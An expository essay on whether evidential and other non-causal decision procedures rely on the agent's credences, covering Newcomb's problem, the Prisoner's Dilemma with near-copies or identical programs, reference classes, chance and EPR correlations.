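# Whether non-causal decision procedures depend on the agent's credences to work

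## Background: credences, correlated choices and two ways to compute expected value

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its options will lead to. A non-causal decision procedure is one that can favour an act for the sake of something the act does not cause. In the usual example, two parties cannot affect each other but probably think alike. One of them reasons that if it cooperates, the other has most likely cooperated too, and it cooperates partly for that reason. Philosophers have argued about this kind of reasoning for more than fifty years. One claim is that it works only because the agent's own degrees of belief, or credences, link the two choices, so an agent with different credences would find no link. To judge that claim, we need to know what credences are and where they enter the calculation of expected value.

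### Credence and conditional credence

A credence is an agent's degree of belief in a proposition, on a scale from 0 to 1. In *Evidential Decision Theory*, Ahmed pictures a rectangle in which every point is one complete way the world might be. A proposition is the region made up of the points where it is true, and the agent's credence in it is the share of the rectangle that the region covers. Credences obey the same rules as areas. None is negative, the whole rectangle counts as 1, and if two propositions cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other holds is the sum of the credences in each. These rules keep an agent's credences consistent with each other, but they leave much open, including how confident anyone should be that it will rain tomorrow.

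A conditional credence, written Cr(B given A), is the agent's credence in B on the supposition that A is true. The standard definition is a ratio:

Cr(B given A) = Cr(A and B) / Cr(A), provided Cr(A) is not zero.

In the picture, this is the share of A's region that B also covers.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* uses the example of someone tossing a coin of unknown bias twice. Suppose the agent thinks it equally likely that the coin lands heads 80% of the time and that it lands heads 20% of the time. The agent's credence in heads is then 0.5 for each toss, and its credence that both tosses will be heads is half of 0.64 plus half of 0.04, or 0.34. Dividing 0.34 by the credence of 0.5 in heads on the first toss gives Cr(second heads given first heads) = 0.68. The same calculation for a first toss of tails gives 0.32. The first toss is evidence about the coin's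 bias, which affects both tosses, but it has no causal effect on the second.

The same can be true of an act as of the toss. If an agent's credence about something else changes when it supposes that it will do one thing rather than another, its act and that other thing are evidentially correlated, whether or not the act has any causal effect on it.

### Why the agent's own probabilities count

It may seem odd to judge a choice by the chooser's opinions when there are facts to be had. Ahmed's answer begins at the racetrack. Anyone who wanted the probability that the horse Red Cadeaux would win the Melbourne Cup in 2011 had no record to count from: he had never run that race, and he had never raced against his rival Dunaden. A bettor could still be more or less confident, and had to bet or not bet on the strength of that confidence. Ahmed supposes a bettor who is 75% confident in Red Cadeaux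 and 25% confident in Dunaden, and who values a win on the first at 8, a win on the second at 10 and a loss at nothing. Multiplying each value by the confidence and adding up gives 6 for a bet on Red Cadeaux and 2.5 for a bet on Dunaden. Sums of this kind are expected values, and the simplest rule is to pick the option with the highest one. (In Bayesian decision theory, the tradition that all the theories below belong to, the probabilities in the sum are the agent's credences.)

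The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains the reason more generally by distinguishing what an agent ought to do given all the facts from what it ought to do given its beliefs. In its example, a rescuer can block one of two mine shafts but does not know which one the miners are in. Given all the facts, the rescuer ought to block the shaft with the miners in it, but given what the rescuer knows, it is arguably better to block neither. Nobody can act on facts they do not have, so a theory meant to guide choice has to start from beliefs. On such a theory, a sensible choice can still turn out worse than a foolish one.

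### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised Newcomb's problem, and *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick, 1969) introduced it to philosophers. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor with an excellent record has already predicted the agent's choice, and has put the million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted one-boxing. The agent knows all of this.

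| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In each column, the lower figure is $1,000 more than the upper one. An option that does better in every column dominates the other, and many philosophers take both boxes for this reason. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* repeats an argument that goes back to Nozick, in which a friend has seen inside the opaque box and wants the agent to do well. The friend will advise taking both boxes whether the opaque box is empty or full. The agent can therefore follow this advice without hearing it, even if no such friend exists.

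The case for taking one box is that people who do so nearly always leave with a million, while people who take two nearly always leave with a thousand, so an agent who wants money should want to be in the first group.

Nozick's own wording already refers to the agent's state of mind. He asks the reader to suppose a being in whose predictions "you have enormous confidence", and offers the being's record as grounds for that confidence, rather than stating its accuracy as a fact about the world.

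### The Prisoner's Dilemma, and the version with near-copies

In the Prisoner's Dilemma two players each choose, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. In the one-shot version they play once and never meet again, so neither has a reputation to protect or a reprisal to fear. With the usual payoffs, the first player gets:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
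| I cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| I defect | 5 | 1 |

The second player faces the same table. Defecting dominates, since 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. But if both players defect, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

In some versions of the game, the players are similar. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes psychological twins who think alike and know it. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) uses two agents that can each see that they have identical source code. The table does not change, and neither player can influence the other, but each player's choice is now good evidence about the other's.

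Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the prisoner's dilemma contains a Newcomb problem for each player. In his version, each prisoner may take a box with $1,000 in it, and each receives a million if and only if the other does not take his own thousand. Lewis argued that the other prisoner can stand in for the predictor. The prediction can come after the choice, as long as the choice has no effect on it. Nobody even has to make a prediction, as long as the million depends on some process that could serve as the basis for one. The best such process would be to build a replica of the agent, put it in the same predicament and watch what it does. Another person, such as the fellow prisoner, is the most readily available replica. Most prisoners will be rather poor replicas of each other, but Lewis pointed out that even quite a poor one is good enough. He himself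 thought it rational to take the thousand in both problems, however alike the two prisoners are.

### Two formulas

Both sides know that dominance arguments can mislead. In the stock example, a student reasons that she will either pass the exam or fail it, that in either case she would have had more fun not studying, and that she should therefore not study. Her mistake is to treat passing as unrelated to studying. A dominance argument works only if the columns of the table are independent of the rows. Decision theorists disagree about what kind of independence this requires, and *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* observes that each camp accuses the other of a mistake like the student's.

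Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the theory that one should choose the act with the highest expected value conditional on performing it. Its classic statement is Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965). Let U be the value the agent sets on an outcome, and let the states S be a list of the ways things might stand, exactly one of which is true. Then:

EDT value of act A = sum over all S of Cr(S given A) × U(A and S).

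The weight on each state is the agent's credence in that state given the act, so it may differ from one act to the next. In the textbook's example, the student's credence in passing is 0.9 if she studies and 0.2 if she does not. Passing is worth 1 with study and 5 without, and failing is worth −8 with study and −2 without. The expected value is then 0.1 for studying and −0.6 for not studying, so she should study.

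Causal decision theory (CDT) is the theory that one should choose the act whose expected causal consequences are best. In the version that David Lewis set out in *Causal decision theory* (1981), the sum runs over hypotheses K about what depends causally on what:

CDT value of act A = sum over all K of Cr(K) × U(A and K).

Each K specifies as fully as possible whether and how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what it does now. Brian Skyrms gave a formula of the same form at about the same time, but his K fully describes the factors the agent cannot influence. Gallow shows in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* that the two versions give the same values under assumptions both men accepted.

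The weights in this second formula are unconditional credences, so they stay the same whichever act the agent is evaluating. CDT still uses conditional credences to calculate U(A and K), which is an average over what might happen if A and K are both true, weighted by credences conditional on both. This is how CDT gets the student's case right. She is sure of a single K, on which studying raises her chance of passing from 0.2 to 0.9, so CDT gives each act the same expected value as EDT did.

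Both EDT and CDT weigh outcomes by the agent's credences, so a causal decision theorist with mistaken beliefs about what causes what will also go wrong. The theories differ only in how they treat the agent's credences about things it cannot influence. EDT conditions these credences on the agent's act, and CDT does not.

### Where the two part ways

For Newcomb's problem, *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* considers an agent who is 95% confident that the prediction is right, whether it supposes that it takes one box or both. Under the EDT formula, one-boxing has an expected value of 0.95 × 1,000,000, or $950,000 (the textbook gives the same amounts in pounds). Two-boxing has an expected value of 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000, or $51,000, so the agent takes one box.

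An agent using the CDT formula assigns credence p to the hypothesis that the million is in the box whatever the agent does, and 1 − p to the hypothesis that the box is empty whatever the agent does. One-boxing is worth p × 1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth 1,000 more. The agent therefore takes both boxes whatever p is, so its confidence in the predictor has no effect on its choice.

The near-copy dilemma works the same way. In another example using the textbook's figures, an agent is 80% confident that the other player will make the same choice it does. With the payoffs above, the EDT value of cooperating is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 0 = 2.4, and the EDT value of defecting is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8, so the agent cooperates. Under CDT, let q be the agent's unconditional credence that the other player cooperates. Cooperating is worth 3q and defecting is worth 5q + (1 − q), which is larger by 1 + q.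 The agent therefore defects whatever q is, even against a perfect copy.

In each problem, a welcome state of affairs (the million in the box, the other player cooperating) is correlated with an act that does nothing to bring it about. An agent following EDT counts this good news in the act's favor, while one following CDT counts only what the act would cause. Gallow, in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, reports causal decision theorists' usual complaint that followers of EDT manage the news at the expense of improving the world. Ahmed, who defends EDT, is fairly happy to accept this description, and he summarizes the theory as doing what you most want to learn that you will do. He thinks the causal picture makes agents seem more independent of the world than they are. In his view, an agent's decision-making is as open to influence from the rest of the world as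 its digestion is, and he sees no reason to reason as though choices came from outside the world. The two sides have not reached a consensus.

### Other procedures under the same name

Lewis called Jeffrey's theory "noncausal" because causes do not appear in it. The word now also covers some later proposals. Under functional decision theory (FDT), one should choose as if fixing the output of one's decision procedure wherever anything runs or models that procedure. An updateless procedure picks the policy that is best by its prior credences and follows it whatever it later learns. These belong with EDT because an agent that follows one of them may also decline the $1,000, or in some cases cooperate with its copy, for the sake of something its act does not cause.

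The fit is imperfect in places. MacDermott and colleagues prefer to see FDT as a relative of CDT that uses a "logical" notion of causation, on which a program's output in one place can affect its output elsewhere. They also describe an updateless form of CDT that takes one box in Newcomb's problem but defects against its twin. The predictor's guess physically depends on the agent's policy, though not on the act, so choosing the best policy secures the million. But the twin's policy does not physically depend on the agent's, because both come from the same source code and neither causes the other.

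## The claim that the correlation lies in the agent's credences

The following example shows why someone might think that only credences link two agents' choices. Alice and Bob are computer programs about to play the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Alice follows EDT, and each program has read the other's code. Neither can predict the other's choice by running its code, because the two are about equally complex and each would have to simulate the other simulating it. Alice can still find evidence in the code. If Bob seems to defect whenever he hits an error, she becomes slightly more confident that he will defect, though she doesn't know how often he hits one. She may also notice that the two programs have similar logical structures, or that the same training method produced both. Such similarities make her more confident that they will make the same choice, but not about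 which choice it will be.

Alice's uncertainty is unusual because she already has all the data. The code determines both outputs, and she lacks only the time to work them out. Uncertainty about what a known program or formula yields is called logical uncertainty. The table gives illustrative credences for Alice before and after she notices the resemblance.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0.25 | 0.45 |
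| Both defect | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Only Alice cooperates | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Only Bob cooperates | 0.25 | 0.05 |

In both columns, Alice thinks Bob is 50% likely to cooperate. In the first column, her choice doesn't change that probability. Cooperating is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 to her and defecting is worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3, so she defects. In the second column, her credence that Bob cooperates is 0.45/0.5 = 0.9 if she cooperates and 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 if she defects. Cooperating is now worth 2.7 and defecting 1.4, so she cooperates.

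Both programs are the same in the two columns. Each has exactly one output in this game, so three of the four rows were always impossible. The columns differ only in Alice's credences and the choice she makes based on them. If Bob reasons as she does, they both cooperate without exchanging a signal, which can make it seem that their credences created the cooperation.

That conclusion could mean three different things:

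- What EDT recommends depends on the agent's credences.
- No fact beyond the credences makes a correlation correct, so 0.9 is no more accurate a figure for Alice than 0.5.
- Alice gets a good result only if Bob has suitable credences too.

The claim would not be specific to correlations if it meant only that recommendations depend on credences. Whether to carry an umbrella depends on a credence about rain, but whether it rains does not. The world also shapes credences about rain, since people who get them badly wrong are repeatedly caught unprepared. The claim becomes interesting if the world does not shape credences about correlations in the same way. It may not, because an agent never gets to test its conditional credence for the act it rejects.

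### How strong the belief has to be

The payoffs determine how strong a correlation the agent has to believe in before EDT recommends cooperating. Suppose that each of two agents can pay $1 to give the other $10. Let p be one agent's credence that the other gives, conditional on giving itself, and let q be its credence that the other gives, conditional on not giving. Under EDT, giving is worth 10p − 1 and not giving is worth 10q. EDT therefore recommends giving when the correlation strength d, defined as p − q, is above 0.1, which is the cost of the gift divided by its benefit. If the agent has the same credence m that the other's choice matches its own whichever choice it makes, then p is m and q is 1 − m, so d is 2m − 1 and m has to be above 0.55.

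Newcomb's problem has the same structure. Leaving the transparent box costs the agent $1,000, and the opaque box may contain $1,000,000, so the agent should take only the opaque box if doing so raises its credence that the million is there by more than 0.001.

Lewis stated this condition in terms of average estimated reliability, which is the average of a and b, where a is the agent's conditional degree of belief that the prediction is correct given that the agent takes the thousand, and b is the same given that the agent declines it. In dollars, declining is worth b × 1,000,000 and taking is worth (1 − a) × 1,000,000 + 1,000. Declining is better when a + b is more than 1.001, so the average must be above 0.5005. For an agent to whom the thousand is worth a tenth as much as the million, the threshold is 0.55, the same as in the gift case.

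This definition refers only to what the agent believes. A predictor with a perfect record falls below 0.5005 if the agent has never heard of the record and thinks the predictor is guessing. Lewis noted that when the estimate is too low, the two conceptions of rationality no longer conflict, and the agent should take the thousand under both.

The low figure also means such problems may be common. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) gives examples such as people predicting whether their spouses will be faithful and employers predicting whether their staff are trustworthy. If the stakes are high enough, these predictions need only be slightly better than random to create a problem like Newcomb's.

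The dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 requires much more confidence in a match. If the agent's confidence in a match is m whichever act she chooses, cooperating is worth 3m and defecting is worth 5(1 − m) + m, or 5 − 4m. Cooperating is therefore better when m is above 5/7, or about 0.71. The threshold depends on the sizes of the payoffs, not just their order. In the version in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, both prisoners get five years if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other gets eight years. The threshold there is 2/3, so the textbook's prisoner, who is 80% confident of a match, stays silent under EDT.

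In this dilemma, unlike in the gift case, d alone does not determine whether an agent cooperates. If the agent's credence that the other cooperates is p given that it cooperates itself and q given that it defects, cooperating is worth 3p and defecting is worth 1 + 4q, so it cooperates only if d is above (1 + q)/3. An agent with p at 0.5 and q at 0.1 has a d of 0.4 and cooperates, since 1.5 is more than 1.4. An agent with p at 0.9 and q at 0.45 has a higher d, 0.45, but defects, since 2.8 is more than 2.7. Defecting gains 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector, so the more an agent expects cooperation whatever it does, the more it gives up by cooperating.

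### CDT depends on credences as well

EDT can recommend different acts to agents with different credences, but this isn't a weakness peculiar to non-causal procedures, because CDT can too. In the problems above, CDT recommends the same act however reliable the agent thinks the predictor is, but only because the agent is certain that its act doesn't influence the prediction.

Suppose instead that an agent in Newcomb's problem has a small credence c that the boxes are rigged, so that taking both makes the million vanish and taking one makes it appear. The rest of its credence goes to the usual story, in which the contents are fixed. One-boxing causes a gain of $999,000 over two-boxing if the boxes are rigged and a loss of $1,000 if they are not. Weighted by c and 1 − c, these give one-boxing an expected advantage of c × 1,000,000 − 1,000 dollars, so CDT recommends it when c is above 0.001.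 CDT thus applies the threshold to the agent's credence that the act would make the difference, while EDT applies the same threshold to the total difference the act makes to the agent's credence in the million.

An exercise in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* shows the same contrast in an ordinary setting. A voter values a win for candidate A at 100, a win for B at −100 and the trouble of voting at −1, so voting is worthwhile if it raises A's chance of winning by more than 1/200. The voter expects a close election but is 99.99% sure that one vote will not decide it, so the influence of this vote is far too small and CDT recommends staying at home. But the voter also thinks that 1–2% of A's supporters will reach the same decision for the same reasons. That many votes could easily matter in a close election, so EDT probably recommends voting.

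The textbook's formulation of the two theories also shows that both rely on credences. In both, an act's value depends on how likely each outcome is on the supposition that the agent performs the act, but the theories use different kinds of supposition. The textbook illustrates the difference with the hypothesis that Nazi Germany succeeded in building nuclear weapons in 1944. Someone who supposes that this in fact happened keeps what they know about the war, including that Hitler used no such weapons, and infers that something, perhaps sabotage, prevented him. Someone who asks what would have happened if Germany had succeeded will probably conclude that Hitler would have used them. EDT weighs outcomes by credences on the first kind of supposition, called indicative, and this version of CDT weighs them by credences on the second kind, called subjunctive.

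CDT has been defined in terms of the agent's credences from early on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Stalnaker proposed in a 1972 letter to Lewis that an agent should weigh outcomes by the probabilities of conditionals such as "if I were to take one box, the prediction would have been one-boxing". Since the act does not cause the prediction, the probability of that conditional equals the agent's probability that the prediction was one-boxing. Everitt and colleagues derive EDT's conditional credences and CDT's unconditional ones from a single model of the environment. They describe this model as the agent's belief rather than the distribution that generates what actually happens.

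In some problems, CDT's advice changes with the agent's beliefs about a predictor even when the agent is sure that it cannot influence the prediction. In an example from the textbook, the agent may take one of three boxes. A transparent box holds £100, and the contents of a red box and a green box depend on which box a demon predicted the agent would take.

| | Predicted red | Predicted green | Predicted transparent |
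|---|---|---|---|
| Take red | £120 | £90 | £100 |
| Take green | £130 | £70 | £100 |
| Take transparent | £100 | £100 | £100 |

If the agent thinks the three predictions equally likely, CDT recommends the red box, which is worth about £103, compared with £100 for each of the others. If the agent is sure the demon predicted red, CDT recommends the green box. If the agent is sure the demon predicted green, CDT recommends the transparent box.

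A mistaken credence can also harm a follower of CDT. In the exam example, studying raises the student's chance of passing from 0.2 to 0.9. Suppose she wrongly believes that her chance is 0.9 either way. By her calculation, studying is worth 0.1 and not studying is worth 4.3, so she does not study, and she will probably fail. Her credences determined whether she studied, but studying would have raised her chance of passing whatever she believed.

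The two theories therefore rely on credences to the same extent, but disagree about which credences matter. A defender of CDT can still object that the student's belief is about a real effect of studying on exam results, while there may be no comparable fact that could make a belief about an evidential correlation correct.

### Copies that match whatever they believe

There is such a fact in at least one kind of case. Suppose a developer makes an exact copy of a deterministic program, so the same input always produces the same output in both. The two programs run in separate simulations, too far apart for a signal to pass between them in time. Their inputs are identical, and show a room with a whiteboard and some markers. Each program can either take $1,000 for itself or send the other $1,000,000, and each cares only about its own money.

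Barring a malfunction, the copies will do the same thing. If one draws a cat on its whiteboard, the other draws the same cat. They could not make the drawings differ even if someone offered them ten million dollars, because any trick that one thought of would also occur to the other. The match does not depend on what either copy believes, and it would hold even if they were certain that they were strangers or had no opinion on the matter.

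Leslie (1991) makes a similar point about a double of himself in the other half of the universe. He distinguishes any evidence he may have that the double would throw stones if he did from the fact that the double would. If he wants a bird killed over there, he need only throw a stone appropriately over here. He calls this "quasi-causing" and says it is not true causation, but is "just as good as true causation for guaranteeing that things get done".

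If an agent gives a credence of 0.5 to matching its exact copy, that credence is therefore inaccurate, though it may be reasonable if nobody has told the agent about the copying. Running the program twice on the same input would reveal the error. This refutes the claim that no fact beyond the credences ever makes a correlation correct. If the agent knows that the other is an exact copy with the same input, it should be certain that the copy cooperates if it cooperates and defects if it defects, which makes d equal to 1.

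Causal decision theorists don't have to deny any of this. Lewis, who would take the thousand in Newcomb's problem, accepted that people who decline it are justified in believing that those who decline will probably get their millions. He disputed whether that belief gave them a reason to decline.

But matching does not by itself make the copies cooperate. Suppose that each copy follows EDT and has a credence of 0.5 that the other will make the same choice, whichever choice it makes itself. Sending the million is then worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $500,000, and taking the thousand is worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $501,000. So each copy takes the thousand and gets only that, though both could have had a million. If their credence in a match had been 0.51, sending the million would have been worth $510,000 and taking the thousand $491,000, so both would have sent the million and received one.

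The copies were perfectly correlated in both versions of the story. Their credences had no effect on whether they would match, but determined whether they both cooperated or both defected. An agent can also believe in a correlation that doesn't exist. An EDT agent that is 90% confident of matching a program that in fact always defects will cooperate with it and get nothing.

Exact copies are the easiest case for the view that correlations are facts. If the copying process introduces small errors, or one program sees a blue hat where the other sees a red one, their choices will probably still match but are not guaranteed to. Lewis wrote that there may be grounds for greater or lesser confidence that a replica will decide as its original does. This suggests that some credences are better supported than others, but he did not offer a way to calculate them.

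Running many such pairs and counting how often their choices match would not measure the correlation. Suppose that two unrelated programs each defect at random 95% of the time. They will make the same choice in about 90% of games (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05), yet the chance that one cooperates is 5% whatever the other does. An EDT agent that knew this would defect, since with Alice and Bob's payoffs its expected payoff is 0.15 from cooperating and 1.2 from defecting. The correlation depends on how often the other program cooperates when the agent cooperates, compared with how often it does so when the agent defects. The claim that nothing outside the agent determines these two frequencies is harder to dismiss for programs that are merely similar than for exact copies.

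### What the other agent has to believe

In some problems, a good result also depends on another agent's credences. In Newcomb's problem it need not, since nobody has to make a prediction. In Lewis's automated version, a computer runs a process that tends to track the agent's choice, and the outcome determines whether a machine puts the million in the box. One-boxers get the million as long as the process tracks their choices.

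In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Alice gets 3 by cooperating only if Bob cooperates too. If Bob follows EDT, he cooperates only if his own credences are above the threshold, so Alice's success depends on his credences as well as hers. If Bob is her exact copy in the same situation, he has the same credences, and she doesn't need to consider them separately. If he is only similar to her, his estimate of the correlation may be below 5/7 while hers is above it, in which case she will cooperate and he will defect.

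Bob might also resemble Alice in most respects but not follow EDT. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, which discusses objections to cooperating because of such correlations, considers an agent that cooperates for this reason and knows that another agent is similar except that it does not reason this way. Their similarity may then not extend to whether they cooperate. The agent therefore needs reason to think that their choices are still correlated once it takes the correlation into account when choosing.

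But the other player does not have to be an EDT agent for the choices to be correlated. Lewis noted that two partners may be alike because both are rational, or because both are prone to the same kinds of irrationality. If Bob cooperates out of a habit he shares with Alice, he may never have formed any credence about her.

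## Where the conditional credences come from and what can correct them

An agent that knows the other player is its exact copy can work out its conditional credences from that fact alone. In other cases it has to rely on what similar agents have done, on what it knows about why their choices match, or on known chances.

### Records of similar agents

An EDT agent may be able to get its conditional credences from observation alone. It can watch others like itself face the same problem, record what they saw, chose and received, and estimate how likely each result is given each choice. MacDermott and colleagues note that observation is not enough for CDT, whose probabilities have to come from an experiment in which an outsider assigns the choices at random, in a way no predictor could have foreseen.

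Koberinski, Dunlap and Harper, in *Do the EPR Correlations Pose a Problem for Causal Decision Theory?*, describe a version of Newcomb's problem in which such records could exist. The open box holds $50, the closed box may hold $1,000, and the predictor is a tester who relies on a personality test the agent took two days ago. The tester needs only a record of being right about 60% of the time. With these sums, EDT recommends taking only the closed box if the agent's credence that it holds $1,000 is more than 0.05 (50/1,000) higher conditional on taking one box than on taking both.

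Suppose the tester has had 1,000 subjects, half of whom took one box. The agent has studied decision theory, as have 100 of the subjects. The table shows how often the closed box held $1,000 and what each choice is worth to an agent that adopts these frequencies as its credences.

| | Full for one-boxers | Full for two-boxers | Difference | Value of one box | Value of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
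| All subjects | 300 of 500 | 200 of 500 | 0.20 | $600 | $450 |
| Those who had studied decision theory | 26 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 0.02 | $520 | $550 |

The agent takes one box if it bases its conditional credences on all the subjects, but both boxes if it bases them only on those who had studied decision theory. This is an instance of the reference-class problem, which arises because an individual belongs to many groups, and the frequencies in those groups can differ.

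The agent could defensibly use either group. The smaller one resembles the agent more closely, but with only 50 people making each choice, luck could easily shift the difference by 0.1. The larger one gives a steadier figure, but its members may be unlike the agent. Narrowing the group further doesn't solve the problem, because only the agent matches the agent in every respect, and the agent hasn't chosen yet. The agent can give some weight to both groups, but how much is a matter of judgement.

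### Knowing why the choices match

Knowing the tester's method would help the agent decide which figure to trust. If the test measures temperament, it may work badly for people who choose according to a theory, so the agent has reason to trust the figure for the smaller group. If the test includes a question about Newcomb's problem, it should work at least as well for people who have studied the subject, so the low figure for them is more likely to be due to chance.

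Mechanisms matter even more to CDT, because the same frequencies can arise from different causes. Cavalcanti (2009), in *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem*, uses a standard example in which smoking doesn't cause cancer, but a gene makes people more likely to smoke and also gives them cancer. The gene occurs in 20% of smokers and 2% of non-smokers. Smoking is worth 1 to the agent and cancer −100. If the agent uses these frequencies as its conditional credences, smoking is worth −19 and not smoking is worth −2 under EDT. CDT recommends smoking, since it is worth 1 more whether or not the agent has the gene. If smoking did cause cancer, the same statistics would lead CDT to advise against it. (Many defenders of EDT argue that the agent's own urge to smoke already reveals what the act would reveal, which would remove the correlation.)

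Cavalcanti points out that watching more rounds of Newcomb's problem gives a CDT agent no reason to revise its causal beliefs. The agent may become surer that one-boxers get the million, but it already attributes this correlation to the predictor's skill. Only evidence against that explanation, such as signs that the boxes are rigged, could give it a reason to revise them.

### Known chances

An agent may also know the chance of an outcome, such as a 50% chance that a fair coin lands heads. Lewis proposed a rule connecting chances with credences, the Principal Principle, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980):

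Cr(A given that the chance of A is x, and E) = x, for any admissible evidence E.

Evidence is admissible, roughly, if it is relevant to an outcome only because it is relevant to the outcome's chance. Past tosses are admissible because they are evidence of how the coin is weighted. A report from a time traveller who has seen the coin land is inadmissible, and an agent that trusts the report should set its credence by the report rather than by the chance.

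In *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, Price (2011) uses this exception against Lewis's own decision theory. In his example, God offers a free bet on a fair coin, which pays $100 for a correct bet on heads or $50 for a correct bet on tails. Going by the chances, betting on heads is worth $50 and betting on tails $25. Satan, who has a crystal ball, truthfully adds that when the agent bets, the coin lands tails about 99% of the time. Given that information, heads is worth about $1 and tails about $49.50. Although the information is inadmissible, by Lewis's rule the agent should use it and bet on tails.

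Price then gives the agent the option of not betting. Satan's information now supports only a credence conditional on betting, and CDT does not weight outcomes by credences conditional on acts. Price concludes that CDT goes back to using 0.5 and recommends heads, so adding an option that nobody would want reverses its advice. Lewis had set aside agents who believe they have foreknowledge of chance events, and wrote that he had no firm views about them.

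But Price's conclusion depends on what the agent expects to do. If its credence that it will bet is b, its unconditional credence in heads is 0.01b + 0.5(1 − b). CDT favors heads only if this is above 1/3, so an agent that is at least 35% confident that it will bet should choose tails. Most agents would be more than 35% confident that they will accept a free bet. In another of Price's versions, the coin determines whether an opaque box will hold a million, and for one-boxers it nearly always lands so that the box does. CDT recommends taking both boxes whatever the agent expects to do, but a causal decision theorist can reply, as in Newcomb's problem, that the coin would have landed the same way regardless of the agent's choice.

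Price also discusses a proposal by the philosopher Ned Hall, who removes the exception by treating chance as already reflecting all the agent's evidence. On this view, the coin has a 99% chance of landing tails once Satan has spoken. Hall and Lewis would recommend the same credence and disagree only about whether to call it the chance.

### The dispute over quantum correlations

Quantum physics supplies correlations whose frequencies are very well established but whose causes are in dispute. They are known as EPR correlations, after Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen. In one arrangement, two distant devices each receive one of a pair of particles. Each device has three settings and gives the output "yes" or "no". Experiments support three facts:

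- When both devices are on the same setting, their outputs always match.
- When they are on different settings, their outputs match 25% of the time.
- Each device taken alone gives "yes" half the time.

The natural explanation is that the particles leave their source with matching instructions, which give a "yes" or "no" answer for each of the three settings, but this predicts too many matches on different settings. At least two of the three answers must be the same, so these outputs would match at least a third of the time on average, more than the observed quarter. The physicist John Bell proved a general result of this kind in 1964. Physicists have considered several alternatives, including faster-than-light influences, particles whose state is correlated with the settings the experimenters will choose, and correlations that have no causal explanation.

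In *Causal Decision Theory and EPR correlations* (2014), Ahmed and Caulton argue that these experiments count against CDT. An agent is offered a bet that the outputs will match when both devices are on the same setting. The bet gains 1 − z if they match and loses z if they don't. Under EDT, the agent's credence in a match is 1, so it accepts the bet for any z below 1. But if the agent thinks that nothing causes the correlation, they argue, CDT must treat the outputs as independent. If the chance of "yes" is x on one device and y on the other, the chance of a match is then xy + (1 − x)(1 − y), which equals 1 only if x and y are both 0 or both 1. If both are 0.5 and z is 0.9, the bet is worth −0.4 under CDT, so the agent declines it even though it always wins.

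An agent that is certain the chances are always both 0 or both 1 would accept this bet. But this certainty amounts to believing in matching instructions, so the agent would misjudge bets on different settings. Ahmed and Caulton apply their argument to three of eight hypotheses about the experiments, and extend it to anyone who gives some credence to any of the three. They concede that it doesn't apply on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics.

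Cavalcanti had already based a game on a related experiment. A contestant and a distant partner each have a long row of boxes. At each box, they each press a red or green button and receive a marble marked +1 or −1. The host multiplies the numbers on each pair of marbles and averages the products for each combination of colours. He adds the averages for red-red, red-green and green-red, and subtracts the average for green-green. The contestant can leave with $1,000 or play for $1,000,000, which she wins if the total is above 2.8. Nearly everyone who plays wins.

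If the numbers on the marbles were unrelated to the choice of buttons, the total should not exceed 2. For one pair of boxes, let a and b be the numbers on the contestant's and the partner's marbles, with subscripts for red and green. The total can then be written as:

a_r(b_r + b_g) + a_g(b_r − b_g).

One of the brackets is always 0 and the other is 2 or −2, so the total is 2 or −2. Pairs of particles can reach 2√2, or about 2.83. In Cavalcanti's story, the host explains that the boxes have predicted which buttons the players will press. A CDT agent who believes him leaves the correlation between the predictions and the players' choices out of her calculation, expects a total of at most 2, and takes the $1,000.

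Cavalcanti adds that the contestant need not be sure of this explanation. If her credence in it is ε and the rest is in faster-than-light causation, her expected total is at most 2ε + 2.83(1 − ε), which is always below 2.83. He argues that the host can therefore always set a winning line that makes her refuse. But the expected total does not determine whether she should play. If ε is 0.1, she is 90% confident that playing would win, so the game is worth $900,000 to her and she plays. To make her refuse, the host would have to raise the sure payment, say to $950,000, and she would then turn down a game that nearly everyone wins.

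Ahmed and Caulton think Cavalcanti misapplies CDT, because he treats the partner's choices as if they were the contestant's own acts. For the contestant, the partner's choices are part of the state of the world, and her credences should reflect what those choices are evidence for.

Koberinski and colleagues reply to both arguments by claiming that EDT and CDT recommend the same bets. On their reading, CDT's credences about what would happen if the agent acted a certain way should equal the chances wherever the agent can evaluate them. The experiments provide overwhelming evidence about the chances, whatever their causal explanation. They also object to the assumption that the outputs are independent. Someone who believes in a correlation without a cause denies this assumption, and a follower of EDT who accepted the assumption would also bet against the experiments.

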